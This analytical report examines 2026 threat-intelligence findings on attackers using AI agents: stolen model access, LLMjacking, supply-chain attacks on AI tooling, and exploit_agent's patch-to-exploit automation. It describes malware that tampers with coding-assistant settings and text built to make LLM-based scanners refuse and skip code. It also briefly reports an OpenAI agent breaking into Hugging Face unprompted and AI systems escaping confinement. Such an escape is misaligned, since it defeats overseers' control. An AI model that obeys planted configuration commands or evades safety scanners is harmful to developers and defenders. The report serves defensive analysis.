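Gizmodo quotes from GTIG's general description of the quarter, which was bolder than these limits might suggest. GTIG wrote that groups were "increasingly" creating highly autonomous systems that could make decisions "without the need for human oversight". The six-hour campaign supports this for part of an attack, and Recon probably does too, but two cases are too few to show how common such systems had become.

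### Reactions to the report

Hultquist was most worried about speed, and predicted in a statement to The Hacker News that criminals "will gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to". After an alarm, someone has to decide whether it is real, find out which accounts the intruder controls and shut them off. If the attack is over by then, the alarm helps only with the clean-up.

Hultquist also said that "we can assume" all hackers now use AI in some way and have benefited from it. That is a sensible assumption for defenders to plan around, but it would be hard to prove, and using AI in some way can mean anything from translating an email to running a team of agents.

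There was less outside comment, and most of it concerned other parts of the report. Ronald Lewis of Black Duck, which sells software security tools, told ITPro that the risks were developing faster than many organisations could "quantify, measure, and govern". He was mainly talking about companies that now have to protect their own AI models and agents as well as their ordinary software.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of harm involving AI. Its entry *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* classifies the cases in Google's report as an AI incident, the category for harm that has already happened. An AI system wrote the entry's summary and the reasons for its classification from press coverage, so the entry adds no independent evidence. The news articles on the six-hour campaign don't add any either, because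 they rely on Google's report and Hultquist's statement.

Official crime figures don't help much yet. EconoTimes reports the case alongside the FBI's 2025 count of about one million internet crime complaints and $20.9 billion in reported losses, 26% more than in 2024. Those figures predate the campaign, include fraud of every kind, and don't separate credential theft or crimes that involved AI from the rest.

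### Advice to defenders

Because the agents used known techniques, most of the advice was familiar. CyberInsider recommends that organisations tightly restrict their cloud credentials and watch for unusual computing and API use. This applies most directly to the organisation whose cloud the attacker took over. If it monitors its cloud, it has a fair chance of noticing the attack, because suddenly scanning thousands of outside systems looks very different from running a company's website.

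The organisations that lost credentials may never have seen an intruder, only one more scan among many. CyberInsider advises replacing any exposed secrets, which makes the stolen copies useless. eSecurity Planet recommends giving each account only the access it needs, so that a thief with one key cannot reach everything. It also recommends keeping logs in one place and using phishing-resistant two-factor authentication, such as a physical security key. Two-factor authentication protects people's passwords well but does little for API keys, because a program normally presents its key without any second proof.

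CyberInsider's more unusual suggestion is to treat AI agents' configuration files as sensitive. These files can contain keys, and an attacker who changes them may be able to change what a company's own agents do.

The six-hour campaign mainly affects how quickly defenders have to do all this. A company that replaces its keys every three months, or reads its alerts the next morning, would have been too late. Software could automatically disable a key when someone uses it suspiciously, though this will sometimes cut off a legitimate program. Google and Mandiant's October post on ARTEX has more detailed guidance on such "machine-speed intrusions".

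According to Mitchell, Google also disabled accounts and improved its models' safety systems, as it usually does. It is unclear whether these steps would have hindered the attacker in the six-hour case, who may have used another company's chatbot.

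## How attackers obtain AI models and attack AI software

An attacker who runs agents needs far more access to AI models than one who types questions into a chatbot. A person may send a few dozen prompts in a day, while an agent calls the model after every step and usually includes much of what it has already found. Vapor Panda's planning agents took in 1.4 billion tokens during one break-in, which would cost $4,200 at an assumed price of $3 per million tokens.

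Heavy use can also attract the model provider's attention, and a paid account can lead investigators back to the attacker. Using someone else's access solves both problems. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) quotes GTIG's Hultquist as saying that attackers gain scale "with agentic tools and by stealing tokens from unwitting third parties".

### Stolen keys and a "private" criminal model

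An AI provider bills the owner of an API key for every request made with it. Unit 42 explains that many providers set no limit on how much text an account can process, because a limit could interrupt customers' work. These providers send the bill later, so the owner may not notice a theft until the bill arrives.

In its February report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a "thriving black market" in stolen keys. Thieves took many of them from badly secured open-source AI tools. Two of these, One API and New API, are popular with people in countries that censor the internet.

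Criminals could also buy a finished service such as Xanthorox, which ran on commercial models although its sellers advertised a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI". Google could see the requests that went to Gemini, even though customers who believed the advert would have thought that no AI company could see them, and it disabled the accounts involved. GTIG concluded that criminals struggle to develop their own models. One misleading advert is weak evidence for that, but the conclusion makes economic sense because training a capable model is very expensive and access to a better one is cheap.

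### Pooled accounts

The Chinese groups in the May report tried to keep many accounts at once. UNC6201 attempted to use a public script that automatically opens premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Google did not say whether this worked, but if it did, the group would get good models at little cost and lose little when a provider closed an account.

UNC5673, which has attacked governments mainly in South and Southeast Asia, used relay services to pool its accounts with several AI companies. A relay sends each request through one of the pooled accounts. The users can share the cost, and each AI company sees only some of their requests. Companies use similar software to manage their own AI accounts, so a relay is not in itself a sign of an attack.

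Google described a shift from "simple experimentation to industrial-scale consumption", but it gave only these two groups as examples and published no figures for accounts or requests. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reports that Okta, a company that sells login software, logged more than 105,000 attempts in a month to sign up for one AI video company's free trials, all from 251 internet addresses. Poison Claude, a resale service with nearly 900 active users, collected $100 bonus credits from Amazon's cloud business and used them to sell cheap access to Claude. "Industrial-scale" fairly describes resellers like these, but there is less evidence that it fits state hackers.

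### Rising prices

According to Mitchell, the September report found that average prices for stolen logins to Gemini, Claude and coding tools such as Cursor Pro had more than doubled in 2026. Stolen access was still cheap. IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times interview with Hultquist, mentions discounts of up to 97%, which would reduce a $200 monthly subscription to $6. Some sellers promised to replace banned accounts for free, which makes bans less effective.

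The higher prices suggest that demand grew, but many of the buyers may not be hackers. Kirk thinks it highly probable that people in China, who cannot directly use the leading American models, are buying access to get around the restrictions. Others may want a bargain. Prices are therefore a poor measure of how many attackers run agents.

Thieves responded to the demand. Mitchell reports that some criminals who use infostealers now also collect coding assistants' settings files, which may contain keys. The operator of the Recon server held stolen secrets that included keys for AI services.

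### Running models at a victim's expense

In April, an intruder used a leaked GitHub access token to get into a company's cloud. Mitchell describes how the intruder then switched on the cloud provider's AI services, set up tools for using models and started new machines. The intruder also asked for a higher limit on graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. All of this was at the victim's expense.

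Google and Mandiant investigated several similar cases for Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking*, published on 2 November 2026. Sugue reports that the victims were in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region, in industries from banking to transport. Several had never activated the AI services that the attackers used. In some cases, charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day.

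The largest bill came from a service called Jet Night. It sold "unlimited" access to leading models for about $60 a month, while one victim faced almost $1 million in costs, according to the Russian article *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026). Covering that bill would take about 16,000 monthly subscriptions. In what seems to be the same case, the attacker sent more than 500,000 requests in less than eight hours, or over 17 a second. Many subscribers together could have sent requests at that rate, so it doesn't prove that agents were responsible.

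Antipov writes that besides running up a bill, attackers sometimes searched the victims' private code and databases for passwords and created hidden accounts so that they could return. A company that finds an AI service it never switched on should probably assume that someone has broken in, and Google and Mandiant advise treating the discovery as a critical security incident.

### UNC6508 and open-weight models

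UNC6508, a Chinese espionage group, may have installed its own AI model in clouds it had broken into. Reuters' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted U.S.,Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* (2026) describes the group's campaign against academic, medical and military research institutions, which ran from September 2023 to November 2025. Ticong's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (2026) reports that the hackers used an open-weight model, so only the victim's own cloud monitoring was likely to reveal the activity. Ticong adds that research institutions already use a lot of computing power, which makes an extra AI workload easier to miss.

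Google only suspects that UNC6508 was responsible, a qualification that Gizmodo leaves out. In the passage Gizmodo quotes, Google also makes a more modest claim, that the group "continues to research how to set up and use AI tools", including open models that run locally. This shows that the group was interested in AI tools, but not what a model did for it. Press accounts do not report whether the model in the hacked clouds ran agents, wrote code or only answered questions.

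### What AI companies can still see

Each of these methods hides more from AI companies than the one before. When an attacker uses a stolen key, the provider still receives the prompts, but they seem to come from a legitimate customer. A relay can spread one group's prompts over several providers and mix them with other people's. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on a hacked server, the model's developer receives nothing, but the attacker usually has to accept a weaker model.

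An AI company can still detect an attacker who uses stolen keys. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who used them to keep up a campaign against several victims, so the keys did not prevent Anthropic from finding it. Access to prompts also helped Anthropic act against the Chinese state group that used Claude for break-ins in 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, the company spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. It could have done neither if the group had been running an open-weight model. Much of GTIG's evidence comes from Gemini prompts, so a group that switches to an open-weight model could disappear from that evidence while using AI more than before.

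### Attacks on the software around models

Google wrote in May that leading models were "highly resilient to direct compromise". Attackers had more success with the software that connects models to companies' data and other programs. This software often holds valuable keys, and developers install a lot of it without checking it closely.

Some attackers disguised malware as add-ons for the agent program OpenClaw. Researchers at VirusTotal reported this in early February. OpenClaw can run commands and read files on its user's computer, so a harmful add-on can do the same. OpenClaw's developers then arranged for VirusTotal to automatically scan every add-on in their public marketplace.

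The main case in Google's reports is UNC6780, a criminal group better known as TeamPCP. It carries out supply chain attacks, which reach victims through software they trust and install. In late March 2026, TeamPCP claimed responsibility for compromising several popular projects on GitHub, including the security scanner Trivy and LiteLLM. Companies use LiteLLM as a gateway that forwards requests from their programs to models from different providers. It needs a key for each provider, so it is an attractive target for anyone who wants to steal AI access.

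TeamPCP got in through tampered packages on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and through harmful changes it submitted to the projects. It then planted SANDCLOCK, a program that steals credentials, and collected GitHub tokens and keys to Amazon's cloud from the systems where developers build their software. A stolen GitHub token may let the thief tamper with another project. Mandiant responded to numerous break-ins connected with the campaign. Google thought the LiteLLM compromise could expose a considerable number of AI keys, but did not say how many the group obtained.

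### DUSTMAKER and coding assistants

GTIG told The Hacker News that TeamPCP used SANDCLOCK in March and April, and a successor called DUSTMAKER from April onwards. SANDCLOCK was written for Linux and also looked for cryptocurrency wallets. DUSTMAKER works on several operating systems and looks mainly for credentials useful for extortion. By September, the group had also attacked npm and Docker Hub, two more places where developers get ready-made software. The group published altered copies of programs that connect AI models to other tools.

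Only DUSTMAKER interferes with AI assistants. SiliconANGLE reports that it puts files in the hidden folders where coding assistants keep their settings, and where a developer is unlikely to notice extra files. Mitchell reports that some of these files made the assistant run the attackers' scripts, so a developer who trusted the assistant could start the malware without opening it.

TeamPCP also tried to get past security scanners that use language models. Some of its malware contained extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons. A model that refuses to process such text might also fail to examine the harmful code below it. Google thinks this was probably the aim, but press accounts do not report whether the tactic fooled any scanner. A fairly simple defence is to treat a refusal as a reason for a person to look at the file.

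### Whether AI ran these attacks

TeamPCP attacked AI software, and there is no public evidence that an AI agent ran the attacks. Google wrote in May that attackers were using "traditional supply chain tactics" against AI software. GTIG describes SANDCLOCK and DUSTMAKER without mentioning that either program calls a model. The victim's coding assistant may run a script that launches DUSTMAKER, but it doesn't choose targets or plan the attack. TeamPCP may have used AI to help write its code, but that would not mean an agent ran the attacks. SiliconANGLE reports that Hultquist considers TeamPCP part of a newer category of attackers, who target the AI systems that companies are installing instead of simply using AI themselves.

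An agent may have attacked GitHub projects a month earlier. Pillar Security's *hackerbot claw adversarial agent targets top github repos* describes a campaign by an account that appeared on 20 February 2026, called itself an "autonomous security research agent" and claimed to run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Anyone can write such a description, but the campaign's public instructions make the claim more believable. The case makes it plausible that an agent could do this kind of work but doesn't show that TeamPCP used one.

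TeamPCP made money from the stolen credentials by partnering with ransomware and extortion groups or by selling them directly. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that the group sold credentials for AI tools to other criminals. A buyer could use these credentials to run agents, but Google has not traced any of them to an agent-run attack.

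GTIG expected other attackers to copy TeamPCP, partly because the code of its malware had become public. By November, a North Korean group called MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE had done something similar, though it may have had the idea independently. *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article on Google's November report, describes how the group attacked cryptocurrency companies in North America and Europe. The group posed as recruiters, tricked people into running a harmful script, and then got into the companies' shared code. It changed the settings stored there for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, so that the assistant downloaded a backdoor when a developer started it. The group did not need a flaw in Claude Code, because teams are meant to share these settings and the settings can include commands.

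According to Cornelißen, attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October and turned one release into a credential stealer. In a separate case, an attacker exploited a LiteLLM flaw that had been public since May. Google wrote that the flaw let someone with a restricted key gain administrator access, but according to LiteLLM's security notice, the attacker must already have that access in the standard set-up. Google has not explained how the attacker got from a restricted key to administrator access.

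### Theft of models and research

Some attackers wanted the AI itself. Reuters reports that UNC6508 sought information on AI, military strategy, drones, cyber warfare and medical research. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the group "specifically targets" proprietary AI research, which probably makes its interests sound too narrow.

Criminals stole AI models and research to demand money for them. Mandiant investigated several such cases in the second quarter of 2026, involving technology, healthcare, pharmaceutical and media companies in North America and Europe. One victim specialises in generating media with AI. Mitchell reports that the attackers took its source code, prompts, model scripts and passwords or keys, and then tried to extort it.

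A stolen model is more useful to a rival than a copy made from its answers. Mitchell says some campaigns to copy Google's models used more than 100 million prompts, but even these would produce only an imitation. Someone with the original model's files can run it straight away, and the stolen code and prompts may show how the company built its product around the model.

In the healthcare case, the attackers stole drug research and a proprietary AI model, and threatened to publish both unless the victim paid. Backups help a company recover from ransomware that encrypts its files, but they cannot stop a thief from publishing a copy. Paying might not stop it either, because the victim cannot check that the thief has deleted every copy. Press accounts do not name the victim or the attackers, or report whether the victim paid or the attackers published anything. They also do not link the theft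 to TeamPCP or describe an AI agent taking part.

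## November 2026: Google declares that autonomous attacks have arrived

On 16 November 2026, Google published its fourth AI threat report of the year and a short statement that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". The main evidence was exploit_agent, an AI system that turned new security updates into attacks on websites that had not installed them. Otto quotes GTIG's claim that attackers had used such tools to automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". GTIG has good evidence for this claim, which covers how the attackers got in, but there is much less evidence that AI ran the rest of the attack.

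### From a security update to an attack

Hackers have long compared a program's code before and after a security update to work out which flaw the maker fixed. They can then attack people who are still running the old version. A flaw that is already public is called an n-day, and it usually has a fix that many users have not installed.

Suppose a website program has 100,000 lines of code and an update changes 30 of them. One new line checks that a user is an administrator before letting them reset someone else's password. The old version presumably lacked the check, so any user could take over any account. A hacker can learn this by reading only the 30 changed lines.

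The exploit_agent system did this continuously for popular web applications. Otto reports that it combined several AI agents with leading commercial models and locally run ones. When a fix came out, the system identified the flaw, drafted an exploit and ran it. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) reports that it could launch the attack without human approval. Faisal's *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (2026) reports that Google published an excerpt in which the system examined the access controls of Spectra, a WordPress add-on. Faisal does not say whether the system found a way in.

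### Why fixed flaws suit AI

A hacker looking for a zero-day doesn't know where the flaw is, or whether there is one worth finding. An update confirms that there was a flaw, and the changed code shows where it was. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that GTIG thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use language models on n-days than to hunt for zero-days, because the material to examine is limited. Faisal adds that release notes and published research often give further clues.

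An exploit for a fixed flaw is also fairly easy to test. The attacker can install both versions of the software on a practice machine. A correct exploit should work on the old version and fail on the new one.

The main disadvantage of an n-day exploit is that it works only on people who have not updated, and there are fewer of them every day. It can still work well for a criminal who is willing to rob any of ten thousand websites, but a spy who needs to get into one well-run ministry may want a zero-day.

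Riley presents exploit_agent as a reversal of GTIG's September position. But exploit_agent attacked flaws that makers had already fixed, so the November finding doesn't contradict the September statement if that statement concerned only zero-days, as SecurityBrief Asia also reports.

### Less time to install updates

Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that such attacks could shorten the time organisations have to respond. He said a fix is public as soon as the maker releases it but protects only those who have installed it.

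Suppose companies install updates once a week, with their update days spread evenly across the week. If attackers need ten days to build an exploit, every company has updated before the exploit is ready. If they need one day, about six in seven companies are still exposed.

Google's clearest example of this speed, in which exploit_agent had no reported part, involved PaperCut, an Australian company whose software manages printers. In late August, attackers combined two flaws in PaperCut's servers and exploited them as zero-days. Riley reports that security researchers, including some at the company Huntress, used language models to build working exploits within a day of the flaws becoming public. Four days after the disclosure, attackers began a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, tracked the campaign. The attackers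 probably used language models to build their exploits, and Information Age adds that they also used models to test known flaws and compile lists of targets.

In one of these break-ins, the attackers took over the main administrator account on the victim's network within minutes. Faisal writes as if this were typical of the campaign, but Riley mentions only one such case. An organisation that updated within a day would have escaped the campaign GreyNoise described, but not necessarily the attackers who exploited the flaws before anyone disclosed them.

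Faisal reports that Google's researchers now consider about 24 hours a realistic time limit for updating systems that face the internet. That limit is hard for large organisations to meet because they usually test an update first in case it breaks something else. If they can't update in time, they can try to block attacks with a firewall or take the system offline.

Exploits that appear quickly don't always work. The makers of PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October. According to Otto, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most did not work and were probably AI-generated. But The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports that attackers exploited a flaw called PHP2Shell, probably one of these two, at a European government body. They accessed scrambled passwords and the secrets behind its two-factor authentication,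 and there were signs that they had used AI agents.

Even failed exploits can cost defenders time, because they have to work out which of several hundred are real.

Attackers may also have more fixes to study. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August, compared with 11 per month earlier in 2026 and an average of eight per month in 2025. One month is not enough to establish a trend, and the count doesn't show how many of the attackers used AI. But once a maker fixes a zero-day, a system like exploit_agent can use the fix to attack anyone who is slow to update.

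### What Google found on the server

The operator of exploit_agent had left its server open to the internet. Besides the system itself, Google found data stolen from victims and scripts for exploring hacked networks, guessing passwords and installing webshells. A webshell is a small program on a hacked website that lets an attacker send it commands. One script deleted webshells left by rival attackers, presumably so the operator would not have to share the victims.

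The victims' data suggested that the operator was most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. In *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, Matthews (2026) notes that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. It is also unclear how much of the data came from exploit_agent's attacks, because the operator could have got some of it by guessing passwords.

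Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the report, told Information Age that the attacker had automated the process as far as gaining "unauthorised access to organisations". By her account, then, the system worked on real victims. Costello described the same case more cautiously, as a system set up to reach "an attempted break-in" without a person steering each step. The unpublished success rate matters because a system that gets into one website in a thousand would be much less dangerous than one that gets into one in ten, even though both would be autonomous.

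Google did not name a group or a country. Otto reports that Google described the hackers as Russian-speaking because of comments in the code, including one in a configuration file about where to enter API keys. Riley quotes that comment's instruction to put them "right here, not in the chat". A criminal could have copied the software from a Russian speaker or planted the comments to mislead investigators. Information Age reports that a Russian speaker may have developed the system, operated it, or both.

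The mention of a chat may also be a clue to how the operator built exploit_agent. AI coding assistants often warn users not to paste secret keys into a conversation, so one may have written the file for a Russian-speaking user. This is only a guess, but it would fit the six-hour campaign in the September report, in which the attacker built an agent system with a coding chatbot.

### Spies, supply chains and fake accounts

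The report's espionage cases involved less automation. Riley reports that an attacker used a multi-agent framework called CAIRN during a break-in in the US aerospace sector. Another attacker customised PentAGI and used it to scan a wide range of organisations in Asia between late August and early October. Otto adds that a group linked to China was building its own automated attack framework, probably for espionage.

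Riley says such frameworks automate "discrete steps" of break-ins, so a person may have done much of the work between the steps in the aerospace case. The scans in Asia resemble those GTIG reported in May, but they covered many more than the two organisations in that report. The Chinese group's framework was still under construction. Press accounts do not include how many organisations the PentAGI user scanned or what the attacker in the aerospace case took.

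Mancini lists effects on supply chains among the report's main trends but gives no cases or figures. In one supply chain case, MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE attacked cryptocurrency companies through the settings of a coding assistant. The hackers had chosen the victims and got into their shared code themselves, so the case is better evidence that AI tools are useful targets than that attacks have become autonomous.

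Influence operations showed a larger change in scale. According to Riley, a commercial contractor used Gemini to help build a platform designed to run more than 100,000 social media accounts through cloud phone farms, which are large collections of phones controlled over the internet. Riley does not report how many accounts were active or whether anyone paid attention to them. Another platform targeted political opinion in Europe and the Middle East. Its operators told an AI model to add camera flaws to generated photographs so that they would look like ordinary smartphone pictures.

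### Google's "Stage 5"

Mancini's article in The Hill on 17 November reports that Google's analysts believed the threat had reached "Stage 5". At this stage, AI models carry out "multiple attack lifecycle stages", or several steps of a break-in, with at least one human operator involved.

The label is hard to interpret without the rest of the scale. Mancini does not define any other stage, say who devised the scale or identify the cases that led Google to choose Stage 5. Otto and Matthews do not mention the scale in their accounts of the report. Stage 5 could be the top of the scale or somewhere in the middle. Its definition includes a human operator, so there may well be a higher stage for attacks without one, but this is only an inference.

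The definition is also fairly easy to meet. The six-hour credential theft campaign in the spring seems to qualify, as does the Chinese state campaign that Anthropic uncovered in September 2025. If the Chinese campaign counts, attackers reached Stage 5 more than a year before the November report. Google may have meant that such attacks had become common, or that it had only recently seen enough of them itself.

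### How autonomous the attacks were

Mancini quotes Google describing attackers who scan updates and build attacks "all without human involvement". Mancini's next paragraph gives the definition of Stage 5, which includes a human operator. The two descriptions can both be true. No person had to approve each exploit, but someone set up exploit_agent, gave it keys to AI models and decided that it should attack websites.

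Some accounts of the case go further than the evidence. Otto writes that Google's analysts believe this was the first cyberattack that AI ran from end to end, with no human in the loop "at any stage of the intrusion". But the sentence Otto quotes from Google covers only the discovery and exploitation of flaws, and Vanderlee's description also stops there. The operator had scripts for exploring the network and installing webshells after a break-in, but it is unclear whether an agent or a person decided when to run them. Someone also had to use the stolen data.

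Attacks that run without human direction are also older than language models. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware spread by itself between computers around the world. It used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, so it was an automated attack on an n-day too. But people had written its exploit in advance, and that exploit didn't work on computers that had the fix. If everyone installs one update, exploit_agent can write an exploit for a flaw fixed in the next one. This ability to produce new attacks is a better reason to call the case a milestone than the lack of human direction.

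Whether exploit_agent was the first also depends on the definition. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* counts seven confirmed incidents between November 2025 and August 2026. One is an attack on Taiwan that Tenable calls autonomous, and that the island's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed on 13 August. Tenable sells security software, so, like Google, it has an interest in drawing attention to such attacks. Its count also includes "semi-autonomous" systems and AI systems that escaped confinement. The list is a good reason to doubt that exploit_agent was the first autonomous AI attack of any kind, but it doesn't disprove Vanderlee's more careful claim that this was the first case GTIG had identified of an attacker automating all the steps from finding a flaw to breaking in.

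In July, an OpenAI agent broke into the hosting platform Hugging Face, in what Mancini describes as the first case of rogue OpenAI models escaping human prompts. If that description is right, nobody had asked the agent to attack Hugging Face. In that respect it was more autonomous than exploit_agent, whose operator built it to break into websites. People who worry about AI acting against human wishes will find the July incident more alarming, while exploit_agent is mainly a case of people using AI to commit crimes.

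### Old methods at greater speed

Hultquist described the change in more modest terms than Google's slogan. Matthews quotes Hultquist as saying that most attackers "are still going after known, unfixed issues", but with much greater speed and scale. The main case fits this description, since comparing versions of a program is an old technique and exploit_agent attacked only flaws that had a fix.

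Attackers were already making more use of known flaws before exploit_agent appeared. According to Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*, attackers got in through other companies' software in 44.5% of break-ins on Google's cloud in the second half of 2025, up from 2.9% in the first half. They mainly exploited flaws that were already public. The share of break-ins that began with weak or missing passwords fell from 47.1% to 27.2%. The figures cover only some of Google's customers, and a few large campaigns may account for much of the jump. They still suggest that slow updating was a serious problem before attackers had agents to exploit it.

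Faisal quotes GTIG's view that the frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", leaving many traces that defenders can detect. Matthews reports that Google expects the technology to become harder to detect and to depend less on people.

The speed probably helps some attackers more than others. Costello thinks well-resourced state hackers keep their advantage in long, sophisticated operations. AI makes it easier for smaller criminal groups to do work that used to require a specialist. The exploit_agent case fits this view fairly well. Building exploits from updates by hand takes skill, yet this operator made the basic mistake of leaving the server open.

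Otto quotes GTIG's judgement that attackers are "highly likely" to continue using these frameworks around the world, because the frameworks are easy to start using, easy to extend with new exploits and able to reach a huge number of targets. The forecast is sensible because attackers have little reason to give up an easy-to-use tool that works even occasionally.

Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) warns about autonomous attacks and explains how the company's product, Google AI Threat Defense, uses Gemini to counter them. According to Mancini, the product also uses other companies' models, data from Wiz, Mandiant's expertise and CodeMender, an AI tool that repairs code. Hultquist said in the same statement that defenders would "have to embrace agentic defense" or risk falling behind.

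Google profits if companies accept this advice, and the main case supports only part of it. The owner of a WordPress site can turn on automatic updates for add-ons without buying an AI product, and this would stop many attacks on n-days. The argument for AI is stronger for a large company with thousands of programs, where staff must find every affected system and check that an update won't break anything. An agent could help them do this within a day. Press accounts of the November report include no test of how much faster Google's product makes that work.

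## How fast attackers adopted AI agents

In February 2026, GTIG had not seen an AI agent take part in a break-in. In November, it described one that attacked websites without waiting for a person's approval. The dates of the attacks suggest that attackers began adopting agents before the autumn, and did so more steadily than a reader might conclude from reading the four reports in order. The reports contain very little about how many attackers adopted agents.

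### When the attacks happened

Google's four reports came out 88, 120 and 69 days apart, and each described attacks that were already weeks or months old. The table lists the main cases in roughly chronological order. It includes one case from Anthropic, which in September 2025 detected a Chinese state group, which it labelled GTG-1002, running Claude as an agent. Most delays are ranges because the companies rarely give exact dates.

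| Case | When it happened | When the company published it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 runs Claude against about 30 organisations | September 2025 | November 2025 (Anthropic) | 1 to 3 months |
| HONESTCUE samples | September 2025 | 12 February 2026 | 135 to 164 days |
| APT31 tries Hexstrike | Probably October to December 2025 | 12 February 2026 | 43 to 134 days |
| PROMPTSPY samples | 10 February 2026 | 11 May 2026 | 90 days |
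| Zero-day exploit written with AI | Undated | 11 May 2026 | Unknown |
| Agents scan two East Asian companies | Probably February to May 2026 | 11 May 2026 | Up to 88 days |
| Six-hour credential theft campaign | April to June 2026 | 8 September 2026 | 70 to 160 days |
| Break-ins with ARTEX | From August 2026 | 30 October 2026 | Up to 90 days |
| exploit_agent | Probably mid-August to mid-November 2026 | 16 November 2026 | Up to 92 days |

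The six-hour campaign shows how misleading the publication dates can be about when attackers adopted agents. CyberInsider dates the campaign to the second quarter of 2026, and 40 of that quarter's 91 days had passed when Google published its May report. If the attack was equally likely on any day of the quarter, there is a 44% chance that it came before the report. The report's most advanced example of attackers using agents was a pair of scans in East Asia, but by then a criminal may already have built a team of agents and used it to steal thousands of credentials.

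The delays also affect how fast the change seems to have been. By publication date, the six-hour campaign came 208 days after the February report, which described no agents in real attacks. Then exploit_agent followed 69 days later, so progress seems to have become three times as fast.

Most of the acceleration disappears when the gaps are measured between attack dates. The February finding covers the last quarter of 2025, which has its midpoint in mid-November. The midpoints for the six-hour campaign and exploit_agent are about 16 May and 1 October, so the two gaps are 182 and 138 days. This calculation is crude, because the second gap could be anything from 47 to 229 days. But it gives little support to the idea of a sudden change in the autumn, although Otto reports that Google called the November findings a "critical inflection point".

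The stated periods are only approximate. Google presented its February report as covering the final quarter of 2025, but GTIG had found the HONESTCUE samples in September. Markovic places exploit_agent in "the past quarter", which could mean July to September. But the same report discusses PHP fixes from 21 October, so Markovic more likely means the three months before publication.

### Three meanings of adoption

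People who ask how fast attackers adopted agents may want to know when the first attacker used one, what share of attackers use them now, or how much of an attack the agents carry out. The answers can differ a lot. One skilled group could automate a whole attack while everyone else was still typing questions into a chatbot, or most attackers could use agents to research their targets without ever using them inside a victim's network.

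Google's reports show that attackers had started using AI agents by a certain date, but new evidence could show that they started earlier. GTIG saw a group try out an agent tool in late 2025 and had seen agents scan real companies by May 2026. In the case Anthropic described, an agent was already breaking into organisations in September 2025.

The reports also show how much of the work agents did. APT31 had Gemini analyse test results and write testing plans, the agents in East Asia scanned and looked for flaws, and those in the six-hour campaign collected credentials in bulk. In November, exploit_agent turned a software update into an attack on people who had not installed it. The six-hour campaign's agents started work after a person had broken into the cloud, while exploit_agent's known role ended with the break-in, so agents did not simply take over one more step each time. Neither case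 shows an agent doing both the break-in and the work that follows it.

Google has published no figure for the share of attackers who use agents. Calculating it would require knowing how many attackers or break-ins GTIG examined in a given period and how many of those involved agents. Hultquist assumes that all hackers now use AI, but that includes uses without agents. Google described the most common uses in May but gave no percentages.

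Google's October post on ARTEX comes closest to indicating what share of attackers used AI agents. It summarizes the September report as finding that "forward leaning" adversaries were "beginning" to move to agents (Google). That wording suggests a minority, but it could mean 2% of attackers or 30%.

The number of break-ins involving AI agents can rise while their share of all break-ins falls. Suppose Mandiant investigates 100 break-ins in one quarter and finds agents in five, then investigates 400 in the next quarter and finds agents in ten. The number of agent cases has doubled, but their share has fallen from 5% to 2.5%. Someone who reads only about the agent cases would think that adoption was growing quickly.

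### Selection, counting and changing evidence

Threat reports are collections of notable cases. GTIG has little reason to write up every hacker who asks Gemini to fix a script, so routine uses are probably underrepresented. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) acknowledges this, describing its cases as "the most notable and novel" that the company had found. Such reports show what the most advanced attackers can do but are a poor guide to what an average attacker does, and the gap between the two may have widened during 2026.

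The sources also count inconsistently. Google counted prompts for APT45, stolen secrets for Recon and companies for the East Asian scans. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) covers another attack framework, involved in break-ins since the autumn. Its headline gives the number of organisations as over 100, but a summary of the same article gives it as hundreds. In one passage, Anthropic says its September report covers eight months. In another, it refers to six months of hacking cases, then dates those cases to a nine-month period, December 2025 to August 2026.

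The sources of Google's main cases also changed. In February, most of the evidence about state hackers came from their conversations with Gemini, which can show someone asking for help but rarely an agent running on another company's model. The main case in September came from Mandiant's investigation inside a victim's cloud, and the one in November came from a server that an attacker had left open. Agents leave much clearer evidence in both places. Some of the apparent move from prompts to agents may therefore reflect the change in sources.

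This probably doesn't explain the whole change. Mandiant was already investigating break-ins in 2025 and would presumably have noticed some agents if they had been common. ARTEX didn't exist before July 2026, so the attacks that used it in the autumn were new.

Google also gains from alarm about agents, because it sells defences against them. This interest is more likely to affect the headline and the choice of cases than the facts of each case, since inventing an attack would risk Google's reputation with Mandiant's customers. Other security companies have the same interest, so their agreement that the danger is growing is weaker evidence than it seems. Their technical findings are more useful, because several of them examined the same tools and found agents in separate break-ins.

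### How hidden attacks affect the picture

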